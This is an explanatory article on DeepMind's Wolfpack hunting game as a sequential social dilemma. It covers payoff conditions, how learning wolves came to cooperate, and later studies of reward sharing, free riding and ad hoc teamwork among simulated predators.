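# The Wolfpack game: cooperative hunting as a sequential social dilemma

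## What is the Wolfpack game, and why is it a social dilemma?

Wolfpack is a simulated hunting game in which two artificial agents play wolves that chase a prey around a grid. The agents learn by trial and error which movements bring them reward. Either wolf can make the catch alone, but both earn more if both are close to the prey when it happens. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced Wolfpack in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), along with Gathering, a game in which two agents compete for apples. They wanted to study cooperation as something agents have to learn how to do, whereas older models had treated it as an option that a player picks.

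In a social dilemma, all players do better by cooperating, yet each has a reason to defect, meaning to pursue its own gain instead. Wolfpack is a social dilemma only at some settings, depending mostly on how large the reward for a joint catch is and how close the second wolf must be to share in it.

### Greed and fear

The standard example of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary of the Wolfpack work for general readers, describes it with two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the silent one serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so if both reason this way, they each serve two years when they could have served one by staying silent.

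Game theorists write the four possible payoffs to a player as letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, and S, the "sucker" payoff, goes to the cooperator on the other side. A game with two players and these two choices is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
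2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The taking-turns condition is the least obvious of these. Without it, two players could earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a slightly weaker version, R ≥ ½(T + S), and notes that only some authors include it in the definition. In research on learning agents, *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four conditions.

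The last condition covers the reasons to defect. If T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, which the literature calls greed. If P > S, a player who expects the partner to defect does better by defecting too, which is called fear. Both terms refer only to the inequalities and don't imply that the agents feel anything. The three classic games differ in which of these motives are present, as shown here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use.

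| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply whatever the partner does. In Chicken, named after two drivers heading straight for each other, the best reply is to do the opposite of the partner, so each driver does best to swerve only if the other drives on. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply is to do the same as the partner. In the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is stable because neither hunter gains by leaving. Hunting hares separately is also stable, and a hunter who doubts the partner has good reason to settle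 for the hare.

### The rules of the hunt

Two wolves and one prey move on the grid, and a wolf captures the prey by touching it. The reward depends on whether the other wolf is within the capture radius, a set distance from the prey. If it is, each wolf receives r_team, even if the other wolf did not help with the hunt. Otherwise, the captor receives r_lone and its partner gets nothing.

Leibo and colleagues explain the larger team reward with a story about scavengers. A lone wolf can kill the prey but may then lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can guard it better and keep more of the meat. No scavengers appear on the grid; the story serves to justify making r_team larger than r_lone. In the story, a second wolf helps after the kill, though it may also help in the chase. The paper describes the reward as proportional to the number of wolves in range. Taken strictly, this would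 fix r_team at twice r_lone, but the researchers varied the ratio in their experiments.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. At each step a wolf can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam, though the paper describes a use for the beam only in Gathering. A wolf sees 15 squares ahead, 10 to each side, and nothing behind it. O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) built a simplified version of the game for *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They give the original map as 20 by 20 squares and note that it is unclear how the original prey moved. This gap matters because prey that is good at escaping makes hunting alone less profitable, and the profit from hunting alone is half of the dilemma.

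In the original Wolfpack game, a lone wolf can catch the prey and earns r_lone for doing so. Without this reward, wolves would have no temptation to hunt alone. Descriptions of the game often leave the impression that only joint captures earn rewards. Morris (2017), in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, wrote of agents set to hunt "for shared rewards" and did not mention the solo catch. TechRadar's *Google's latest AI tests show computers are just as selfish as humans* correctly reported that a predator scores at every catch and scores more if its teammate is close. Some of the confusion may come from later games with the same name, such as the one in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), where a capture takes at least two hunters.

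A wolf may be tempted to hunt alone because cooperating takes time. A wolf that holds back until its partner arrives gives up steps in which it could have made a catch, and a wolf that goes to find its partner may be out of range when the partner strikes. The payment rule itself does not make a wolf worse off for having company. The wolves do not split a fixed prize, and a captor whose partner is in range earns r_team instead of r_lone. Whether this bonus is worth the delay depends on what the other wolf is doing, so a social dilemma can arise.

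### Why "cooperate" is not a move

In the classic games, a player makes a single choice, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A wolf has eight actions, none of which is "cooperate". A wolf standing still three squares from the prey might be waiting for its partner, or making one of the random moves that agents make while they learn. An observer can distinguish the two only by watching for longer, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies, the rules agents use to choose actions from what they observe.

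Wolfpack differs from a two-by-two table in other ways. Cooperation comes in degrees, since a wolf may wait for its partner on seven hunts out of ten. The two wolves' decisions are not really simultaneous, because a wolf that sees its partner turn towards the prey can still change course. Each wolf also sees only part of the grid. Finally, the table can't show that one kind of behaviour may be much harder to learn than the other, a difference that mattered a good deal in the experiments.

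A Markov game has room for all this. It is a game of many steps in which the players' joint actions change a shared state and earn each player rewards. In Wolfpack the state includes where the wolves and the prey are and which way the wolves face. The formal description lists the possible states, what each player observes in each state, the actions open to each player, the probability of every next state given the current state and both players' actions, and each player's reward. Player i's long-run payoff from a starting state is then the expected value of

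r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …

where r_i(t) is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. The default in the Wolfpack experiments was 0.99, so that a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. A matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with a single state in which both players see everything.

Each wolf learned its policy with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the wolf's current view and learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run reward of each of its eight possible actions. The learning rule shifts the estimate for a move towards the reward that followed plus 0.99 times the highest estimate in the new position. Training applies this rule to random samples from a continually updated store of 100,000 recent moves. At the start of training, all of a wolf's moves are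 random. The random share falls steadily to one in ten, and on the remaining moves the wolf takes the action with the highest estimate.

The wolves were independent learners, meaning each learned alone and treated the other as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an agent can safely do this while the other's policy stays fixed, but not while both are learning, because each agent's environment then keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues knowingly accepted this problem because they wanted to describe what happens when agents follow a particular learning rule rather than find the best way to play. They treat the simplification as a form of bounded rationality, in which neither agent reasons about how the other learns.

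### From trained wolves to a payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma (SSD) to connect thousands of small moves with R, P, S and T. The definition starts with a Markov game and two sets of policies with no member in common, one for cooperation and one for defection. With one policy chosen from each set, R is a player's long-run payoff when both players use the cooperative policy, and P is the payoff when both use the defecting one. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is an SSD if there are states from which these four payoffs satisfy the four conditions for a social dilemma.

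So the definition applies to a game together with two sets of policies, and the same grid and rewards might not meet it with other policies. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) has a closely related definition that also uses two separate sets of policies. Restricting players to a choice between fixed policies is usually called empirical game-theoretic analysis, the term used in that paper.

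Nobody can work out the four payoffs from the rules of Wolfpack alone, because they depend on how well trained wolves hunt. The researchers therefore estimated them by playing policies against each other:

1. Train pairs of wolves in many environments, each with its own capture radius and its own ratio of r_team to r_lone.
2. Label the policies. Those from environments with a large radius and a large bonus count as cooperative, and those from environments with a small radius and a small bonus count as defecting.
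3. Draw a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player, and play the four possible pairings for an episode each.
4. Enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
5. Repeat with new draws and average, until the numbers in the cells settle.

The table that comes out is the empirical payoff matrix. Each setting of the game has its own.

The labels "cooperative" and "defecting" call for some caution, because in practice policies were labelled by the environment in which they were trained. The formal definition suggests labelling them by behaviour, with policies below one threshold counted as cooperative, those above another as defecting, and those in between as neither. The obvious measure for Wolfpack was the lone-wolf capture rate, which is two minus the average number of wolves per capture. It is 1 for wolves that always catch alone and 0 for wolves that always catch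 together. Under the labelling actually used, a wolf that learned to hunt alone in an environment that encouraged cooperation would still have been labelled a cooperator. The shortcut is reasonable to the extent that the environment shaped behaviour, which on average it did. But the matrix compares wolves trained under different conditions, and it doesn't show whether some third policy would have beaten both.

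O'Callaghan and Mannion's simplified Wolfpack fails the test for a social dilemma. They found that cooperating earned a higher reward whatever the partner did, so neither greed nor fear gave players a reason to defect. Their matrix is not quite comparable, though, because they scored cooperators by team captures and defectors by lone captures, so comparing T with R compares two different kinds of catch.

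### A worked example

An invented example shows how the reward and the radius determine which game the wolves are in. In this example, a new prey appears after every capture, rewards are not discounted, r_lone = 1 and r_team = r. Two pack hunters make 20 joint captures per episode, so each earns R = 20r. Two lone wolves make 20 solo captures each, so each earns P = 20.

When a lone wolf is paired with a pack hunter, the lone wolf doesn't wait, so it makes 30 captures. Its partner happens to be in range for k of them. The lone wolf earns r for each of those k captures and 1 for each of the others, so T = 30 − k + kr. The pack hunter earns r for each of the k captures and nothing for the others, so S = kr.

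| r | k | R | T | S | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 20 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 35 | 10 | 20 | Stag Hunt |
| 1.5 | 14 | 30 | 37 | 21 | 20 | Chicken |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | no dilemma |

With r = 1.5 and k = 10, a wolf does better by hunting alone, whether its partner is a pack hunter (35 rather than 30) or a lone hunter (20 rather than 15). Yet two wolves that both hunt alone get 20 each, when they could have had 30 each by hunting together. Doubling the bonus to r = 3 removes the dilemma, because pack hunting is then better with either kind of partner.

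In the Stag Hunt row, two wolves that hunt as a pack earn 40 each, and neither gains by leaving. But a wolf with no reason to trust its partner can expect to do better alone. If it thinks its partner is equally likely to do either, it can expect 25 from pack hunting (the average of 40 and 10) and 27.5 from hunting alone (the average of 35 and 20).

For k below 20, greed disappears once r reaches (30 − k)/(20 − k), and fear disappears once r reaches 20/k. At k = 10, both disappear at r = 2, so the game goes straight from Prisoner's Dilemma to no dilemma. At k = 5, greed disappears at about r = 1.67, but fear lasts until r = 4 because a pack hunter with a selfish partner is so rarely near a kill that only a large bonus makes up for it. At k = 14, fear disappears first, at about r = 1.43, because the pack hunter now shares in nearly half of the lone wolf's catches. Greed lasts until about r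 = 2.67.

In the real game, a wider capture radius would tend to raise k, because the same two wolves on the same paths would count as being together more often. The two settings the researchers varied, the bonus and the radius, can therefore change the kind of dilemma as well as its strength. When Leibo and colleagues measured Wolfpack's payoff matrices, they found all three classic games, along with some cases that were not dilemmas.

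## When did the wolves learn to hunt together?

Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger, the capture radius was wider, or the wolves had larger neural networks. The effect of network size is surprising because larger networks made agents less cooperative in Gathering, the apple game. Leibo and colleagues attributed the difference to how hard each kind of behaviour is to learn. This explanation is plausible and has some support from later work, but their experiments did not test it separately.

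The wolves were simple learners. By default, each wolf's DQN had only two hidden layers of 32 units between the colour image of the 16 by 21 squares in view and the reward estimates. If every unit connects to everything in the layer before it, the network has about 34,000 adjustable numbers. It also had no memory of earlier views, so a wolf that turned its back on its partner kept no record of where the partner was.

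### The bonus and the radius

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of wolves at many combinations of bonus (r_team divided by r_lone) and capture radius, then counted the wolves in range at each capture. The average count rose with both the bonus and the radius.

The result for the bonus is stronger than the result for the radius. At a fixed radius, changing the bonus doesn't affect how the researchers count wolves, so a higher count must come from a change in the wolves' behaviour. Changing the radius changes which wolves are counted. Suppose a pair of wolves makes 100 captures, and the second wolf is within three squares of the prey at 20 of them and within six squares at 50. The lone-wolf capture rate is 0.8 with a radius of three and 0.5 with a radius of six, even though the wolves moved in the same way. A wider radius probably changes behaviour too, since a wolf doesn't have to wait as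 long to collect the team reward, but the measure mixes the two effects. Counting every pair's captures at the same radius would separate them, but the paper's text and captions don't mention such a check.

The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. In some pairs, the wolves first found each other and then went after the prey together, which required keeping track of each other during the chase. In others, one wolf found the prey first and waited for its partner before making the catch. The waiting wolf had to stay near moving prey without touching it and recognise when its partner was close enough.

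The two hunting styles may be a problem for the payoff matrices, in which the researchers found all three classic dilemmas. They filled in the matrices by pairing policies that had not necessarily trained together, and a wolf that waits by the prey may do badly with a partner that expects to meet first. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows how large such losses can be. For that paper, researchers trained pairs of independent learners several times in a game of laser tag, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. The average reward fell by 34 per cent on one map and by 72 per cent on another, where the agents could see less of the map. It fell by only 0.3 per cent in a version of Gathering without tagging, where agents hardly need to take account of each other.

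They did not run this test on Wolfpack, but pack hunting depends on the partner much more than picking apples does. If pack hunters from different runs worked badly together, the matrices would understate R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Greed (T > R) would then look more common than it was among wolves that had trained together.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. A collected apple grows back after a set time, and the longer that takes, the scarcer apples are. Either agent can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples alone while the other agent is out. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated frequent firing as defection, which they measured by the number of times an agent fired relative to the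 time both agents were in play.

After 40 million training steps (40,000 episodes), agents fired more where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences mostly appeared early in training and lasted. When firing rates changed later, they nearly always rose.

Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple. Fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never does.

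The researchers then changed the agents themselves in three ways, with these effects on defection.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | more defection | less defection |
| Higher discount factor | more defection | more defection |
| Larger store of past moves | less defection | less defection |

Only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Leibo and colleagues explain this by which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, defection is harder because an agent must line up its beam with a moving target. It can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, though two agents must still avoid going for the same apple to be fully efficient. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a pack hunter has to adjust its moves to its partner's position, while a lone wolf only has to catch the prey. On this account, a small network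 can learn the easier behaviour in each game, and a larger one has a better chance of also learning the harder one.

A payoff matrix can't show this difference because its entries measure only what each policy earns once an agent has learned it, not how large a network the agent needed to learn it. Two games can therefore have the same R, P, S and T even though cooperation is easy to learn in one and hard in the other. Subtracting a penalty for learning difficulty from each payoff would make the payoffs depend on the size of the agent's network, which is not part of the rules of the game.

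*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post from the REINS research project at Utrecht University, dismissed the result as obvious: "Of course it all depends on the game." The writer argued that cooperation pays in some games and not in others, and that the difference shows more clearly when agents can use more sophisticated strategies. But the writer also swapped the two results, reporting that greater complexity led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which weakens the claim that the outcome was obvious.

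The original paper contains an answer to this objection. Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so a researcher who had only the matrices would model them the same way and expect similar results. But larger networks pushed behaviour in opposite directions in the two games, so the games differ in a way that affects cooperation and that the matrices leave out.

Leibo and colleagues found that network size had opposite effects in two games that can both be Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the payoffs could still explain the difference. Wolfpack was a Prisoner's Dilemma only at some settings, and they do not say which of the bonuses they tested made it one. To rule out the payoffs as the cause, they would have needed to compare the two games at settings with matching payoff matrices.

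### Is difficulty the reason?

One direct test of the explanation would be to keep the rewards fixed and make one behaviour harder to learn. Another would be to measure how large a network has to be to learn to aim at a moving rival, or to wait for a partner, in isolation. The 2017 experiments included neither test, and the results on the two measures of defection could have other explanations.

In Gathering, the researchers counted all shots, including misses, so a higher rate of firing is not evidence of the better aim that the explanation describes. The online essay *What counts as defection?* criticises the measure for treating firing as defection without a formal test. The essay suggests choosing a desired way of playing that does not use the beam, then using the payoffs to work out which departures from it count as defection.

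In Wolfpack, two wolves that are each good at chasing the same prey will often be close to it at the same moment. Larger networks could therefore lower the lone-wolf capture rate just by making each wolf a better hunter, even if the wolves ignored each other. Pairing each trained wolf with a partner that moves at random would help distinguish coordination from better chasing, because only a wolf that had learned to coordinate should hold back from the prey until the partner wandered into range.

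It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between small and large networks is due to chance, because the paper's text and captions do not give the number of training runs behind each result or report any significance tests. Such omissions were common. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on agents that learn to work together, and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Chance seems a less likely explanation in Gathering, because Leibo and colleagues report in their summary for general readers that larger networks fired more however scarce the apples were.

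A later experiment, *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024), came closer to the direct test. It placed two agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent earned 25 for reaching the stag together with its partner, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for reaching the stag alone. An episode ended once both had received a reward. The researchers kept these rewards fixed and varied how predictable the environment was. The agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and the stag either walked towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. This gave eight versions of the game, with five training runs for each.

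In all four versions where the stag approached the agents, they learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In three of the four versions with a wandering stag, they settled almost entirely for plants. Training for twelve times as long and searching for better learning settings did not help.

The agents could learn to hunt in those three versions. Yasir and colleagues first trained new pairs with no reward for plants, then restored that reward. These pairs kept hunting often enough to earn far more than they could have from plants. In payoff matrices built with the 2017 method, two hunters earned about 8 to 15 each, two plant collectors about 2 each, and a hunter with a plant-collecting partner less than 1. All three versions were therefore Stag Hunts, and agents that started from scratch missed an outcome worth at least four times what they got.

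This is good evidence that agents may fail to cooperate because cooperation is hard to learn, even when the payoff is high. It does not fully separate difficulty from payoff, since a wandering stag is also riskier to hunt for agents that already know how, because it is harder to catch. Cooperation also did not decline steadily as the researchers added randomness. It collapsed when only the stag's movement was random, but survived when the stag's starting place was random too. Yasir and colleagues did not compare network sizes, so their experiment supports only half of the 2017 explanation and does not show that larger networks would have solved the problem.

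### Discounting and stored experience

Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, defected more in both games. Leibo and colleagues reasonably explain the Gathering result by noting that removing a rival brings no immediate reward but lets an agent collect apples without interference later. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to fire at rivals.

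They give no explanation for Wolfpack, where one might expect the opposite. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up an early reward for a larger one later, so a wolf that gives more weight to the future should be more willing to wait. Suppose a wolf takes 30 steps to make a catch alone, waiting for its partner adds 20 steps, and the team reward is twice the lone reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of joint catches is worth about 8 per cent more than an endless series of lone ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth less than a quarter as much.

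This calculation may be wrong because it assumes that the wolf already knows how to do both. With a higher discount factor, a wolf has to estimate rewards further ahead, and these depend more on the future moves of a partner that is still learning. Cooperation could therefore be more valuable to such a wolf but also harder for it to learn. This is a guess that the 2017 experiments can't confirm.

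Recent theory also links cooperation to valuing future rewards, though in simpler games. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use a similar learning rule in a game where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. When the same two agents meet repeatedly and can see what both did last time, one stable outcome is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a strategy of cooperating if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defecting otherwise. It is stable when the discount factor is above c/(b − c), which is 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1.

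In that game, an agent that defects now loses its partner's cooperation in the next round. The wolves had no memory of earlier hunts, so they could not withhold cooperation in response to an earlier lone kill. Geng and colleagues also found stable cooperation among agents without such a memory, but there defection damaged a shared environment and lowered the benefits available later. Wolfpack's rules include no such lasting damage. The discount factor also applies to whole rounds in their games but to single steps in Wolfpack. Their results therefore neither contradict nor explain the 2017 finding.

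Finally, Leibo and colleagues enlarged the store of past moves from which each agent learned, from 100,000 moves to 1,000,000. Agents then defected less in both games. They attribute this to the larger store giving each agent more experience of how the other behaves. They suggest that this experience helps agents in Gathering more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and gives the wolves in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

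However, much of the extra experience is old. At 1,000 steps per episode, the smaller store goes back 100 episodes and the larger one 1,000, and the other agent keeps learning all that time. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warned that old experience can confuse an agent because the other agent no longer behaves as it did then. They cited the Wolfpack work as an example of keeping the store small to avoid this problem.

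If outdated experience had been a serious problem in Wolfpack, the larger store should have made it harder for wolves to coordinate. They cooperated more, so perhaps their partners changed slowly enough for old experience to remain useful. A larger store could also help a wolf learn any difficult behaviour, including pack hunting. Foerster and colleagues note that stored experience steadies the training of a neural network and keeps it from fitting too closely to recent events.

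## What happens when the rules for rewarding the catch change?

Whether sharing the reward helps simulated hunters depends partly on the penalty for hunting. In one study, sharing led predators to leave the work to others, and selfish predators had a larger advantage when movement was penalized. In another, movement carried no penalty, and sharing helped pairs catch prey that was too fast for either predator alone. A later version of Wolfpack gives no reward for a solo catch, which removes the temptation to hunt alone, but a hunter still has reason to doubt its partner.

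### When sharing invites free riding

Biologists often treat meat sharing as a major incentive for group hunting, but most of their evidence is correlational. In a simulation, researchers can change how predators share and keep everything else the same. Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting*, did this with learning predators in groups of different sizes. In some groups each predator kept the reward for its own catches, and in others the predators shared it. The researchers also varied how hard the prey was to catch and the penalty for moving.

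Selfish predators caught more prey than predators that shared the catch. Their advantage was largest when the prey was hard to catch, the group was large and moving carried a large penalty. Groups that shared also stopped improving with added members while they were still small.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to free riding, in which a predator takes its share of the catch and leaves the effort to others. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) sets out the general argument. In a team of n members with equal shares, each member receives only 1/n of what its effort adds but bears the full burden of that effort. A self-interested member will therefore make less effort as the team grows.

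An invented example with two predators shows how this creates a social dilemma. A catch is worth 1. One predator chasing alone succeeds half the time. Two chasing together succeed 80 per cent of the time, and each is equally likely to be the captor.

| Reward rule | Both chase (R) | Rest while partner chases (T) | Chase while partner rests (S) | Both rest (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captor keeps all, chasing costs 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
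| Equal shares, chasing costs 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Equal shares, chasing is free | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the captor keeps everything, chasing is better whatever the partner does. With equal shares and a penalty for chasing, a predator whose partner chases gets 0.25 by resting and 0.2 by chasing, so there is greed and the game is Chicken. Without the penalty, the greed disappears. In a group of six with equal shares, a predator that chased while the other five rested would gain about 0.08 from its share but lose 0.2 to the penalty, so no predator would start chasing.

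Zhao and colleagues conclude that coordinated hunting with shared rewards is not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing only its own behaviour. In the example with two predators, this conclusion holds for equal shares only if chasing carries a penalty. Without one, neither predator gains by resting while the other hunts.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) combines the same two rules in a hunting task to create a free-rider problem. Two predators share the rewards of their captures, but each loses 0.5 in reward for every step it takes.

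### When sharing helps

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) found a case in which sharing the reward improved the hunt. Their predators were independent learners like the 2017 wolves, each with its own improved form of DQN. One, two or three of them chased a single prey, also a learning agent, around a walled square for up to 30 seconds. Touching the prey earned one point and leaving the area lost one point, but there was no penalty for moving. The predators could accelerate at 120, 100 or 80 per cent of the prey's rate. In groups, either the captor alone received the reward or all the predators did.

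At the two higher speeds, a lone predator caught the prey in about 99 per cent of episodes, so a partner could add little. At the lowest speed, a lone predator rarely succeeded and larger groups did better. Groups would do somewhat better even if the predators ignored each other, because more hunters have more chances. If one predator succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent predators succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, that gives 0.19 for a pair and 0.27 for a trio. The slow groups improved on solo hunting by much more than this formula predicts, except for pairs with individual rewards.

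The predators' movements suggest why sharing helped pairs. With individual rewards, both predators spent their time in much the same places as the prey (their position maps had correlations of 0.83 and 0.78 with the prey's). With shared rewards, one predator still followed the prey (0.65), but the other's positions were almost uncorrelated with the prey's (0.01). The first acted as a chaser and the second as a blocker, which covers an escape route. Blocking can help a partner make the catch, so a predator has more reason to block when it shares the reward.

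Trios did about as well without sharing the reward as with it. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the walls were partly responsible, because predators sometimes trapped the prey between the edge of the area and another predator chasing it, even when only the captor was rewarded. One of the paper's reviewers asked whether "cooperation" was the right word for hunting without a shared reward. The researchers agreed that it was a more limited form of cooperation, and compared it to moray eels and groupers, which hunt together without sharing individual prey but may each get some of the catches over time.

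The ten random seeds in these tests set different starting positions and were not separate training runs, so the results give little evidence of whether pairs would divide the roles the same way if they trained again. This matters because the benefit of sharing appeared at only one group size.

The hunting skills carried over to unfamiliar prey. Ten men aged 22 to 25 steered the prey with a joystick for 50 episodes in each condition, and the predators again succeeded more often in larger groups. A lone predator sometimes behaved oddly against a human, for example by staying in one place, but pairs and trios rarely did. The human players were easier to catch than the trained prey. This test compared group sizes, so it adds little evidence about sharing.

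### Can both results be right?

A likely reason the two studies disagree is the penalty for moving. Zhao and colleagues found that selfish predators had a larger advantage when this penalty was higher, whereas the simulation by Tsutsui and colleagues had no such penalty. A predator in that simulation could save nothing by resting, while a blocker could gain from its partner's catch.

The size of each reward may also matter. If predators split a reward equally, each share shrinks as the group grows. Tsutsui and colleagues write that every predator received a reward when one of them caught the prey, and they don't mention dividing the point. If each predator received the full point, adding another did not reduce what the others earned.

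The findings on difficult prey are harder to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues found that selfish predators had their greatest advantage when hunting was difficult, whereas Tsutsui and colleagues found that sharing helped only when a lone predator struggled. Difficulty may both make resting more tempting, because a long chase takes more effort, and make a blocker more useful, because the prey can outrun a single predator. If so, fast prey would favour sharing when movement takes little effort and selfish rewards when it takes a lot. Adding a penalty for movement to the simulation by Tsutsui and colleagues would test this.

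The studies also used different learning algorithms, which could affect how well predators learn from a shared reward. An independent learner that earns a point for its partner's catch may credit whatever it was doing at the time, even if that didn't help. This should make shared rewards harder to learn from, yet the independent learners were the ones that benefited from them. So this weakness can't explain why the studies disagree, though other differences between the algorithms might.

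The original Wolfpack rule falls between individual and shared rewards, because a wolf earns something from its partner's kill only if it is close enough. A wolf that blocked a distant escape route would earn nothing unless the chase ended near it. Wolfpack has no stated penalty for moving, so a wolf gains nothing by standing still, but it can free ride by following its partner without helping. If the capture radius covered the whole grid, both wolves would earn r_team from every catch, and one could wait in a corner while the other hunted. With a very small radius, the rule would be close to individual reward.

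### Wolfpack without a solo catch

Rahman, Höpner and colleagues removed the solo catch when they rebuilt Wolfpack for *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*. On their 10 by 10 grid, a capture requires at least two hunters next to the prey. Each hunter in the pack then receives a reward equal to twice the pack's size, so two hunters get 4 each and three get 6 each. An extra hunter therefore increases the others' rewards, whereas splitting a fixed reward equally would reduce them. A hunter that stands next to prey without a teammate beside it loses 0.5.

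Suppose two hunters are near the prey, and each must either step up to it or hold back. The rewards give these payoffs:

- Both step up: R = 4.
- Both hold back: P = 0.
- One steps up alone: S = −0.5.
- One holds back while the other steps up: T = 0.

Wolves are no longer tempted to hunt alone, since T is far below R. Fear remains because P is greater than S, which makes this a Stag Hunt. But the fear is weak, because if the partner steps up with probability p, stepping up is worth 4p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p is above one in nine. Waiting beside the prey is riskier. If the penalty applies at every step, eight steps of waiting cancel out a hunter's reward for a catch in a pair.

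A larger penalty can stop agents from learning to hunt at all. In a similar task in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the team receives a reward of 10 for a joint capture and, in one setting, a penalty of 4 for a lone attempt. If an untrained partner joins only one attempt in six, each attempt loses about 1.7 on average, so an agent may learn to avoid attempting captures before its partner becomes reliable. With Rahman and colleagues' rewards, an attempt with the same partner would still gain 0.25 on average.

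Small changes to the rewards can also remove the dilemma. The Wolfpack variant in *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL* (2024) still requires two hunters for a capture but drops the earlier version's additional rewards for being near the prey. If those rewards included the 0.5 penalty, a hunter loses nothing by stepping up alone. P and S are then equal, and neither greed nor fear remains.

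### Hunting with unfamiliar partners

Rahman and colleagues built their version to study ad hoc teamwork, the problem of making an agent that works well with teammates it has never trained with. They trained one agent, the learner, while its teammates followed fixed policies and entered or left during the hunt. Some teammates moved at random, some ran at the nearest prey, and others waited three to five squares away until another hunter came close. The learner could therefore rely on some teammates for help but not on others. Since the teammates did not learn, the experiment can't show whether two learning hunters would come to avoid the prey because neither expected the other to help.

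The method, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), uses three networks. The first summarises how each teammate has behaved so far. The second uses these summaries to predict the teammates' next moves. The third estimates what each combination of moves is worth to the learner by adding up a value for each agent's move and a value for each pair of moves. The learner then weights these estimates by the predicted probabilities and chooses the move with the highest expected value. In the example above, this means estimating p and then working out whether stepping up is worth the risk.

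The researchers trained learners in teams of up to three and tested them in teams of up to five. Two versions of GPL averaged 36.4 and 37.6 points per episode, compared with 30.9 for the best alternative. For comparison, nine catches in a pair would earn a hunter 36 points. The averages come from eight training runs per method, and neither GPL version's 95 per cent confidence interval overlaps with the best alternative's.

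That alternative also predicted teammates' moves, but used the predictions as extra input to its network. The same kind of network without predictions earned only 8.9 points, so the predictions seem to have helped a great deal. But adding predictions to a simpler network lowered its score from 20.6 to 14.2, so the benefit depended on how the network used them.

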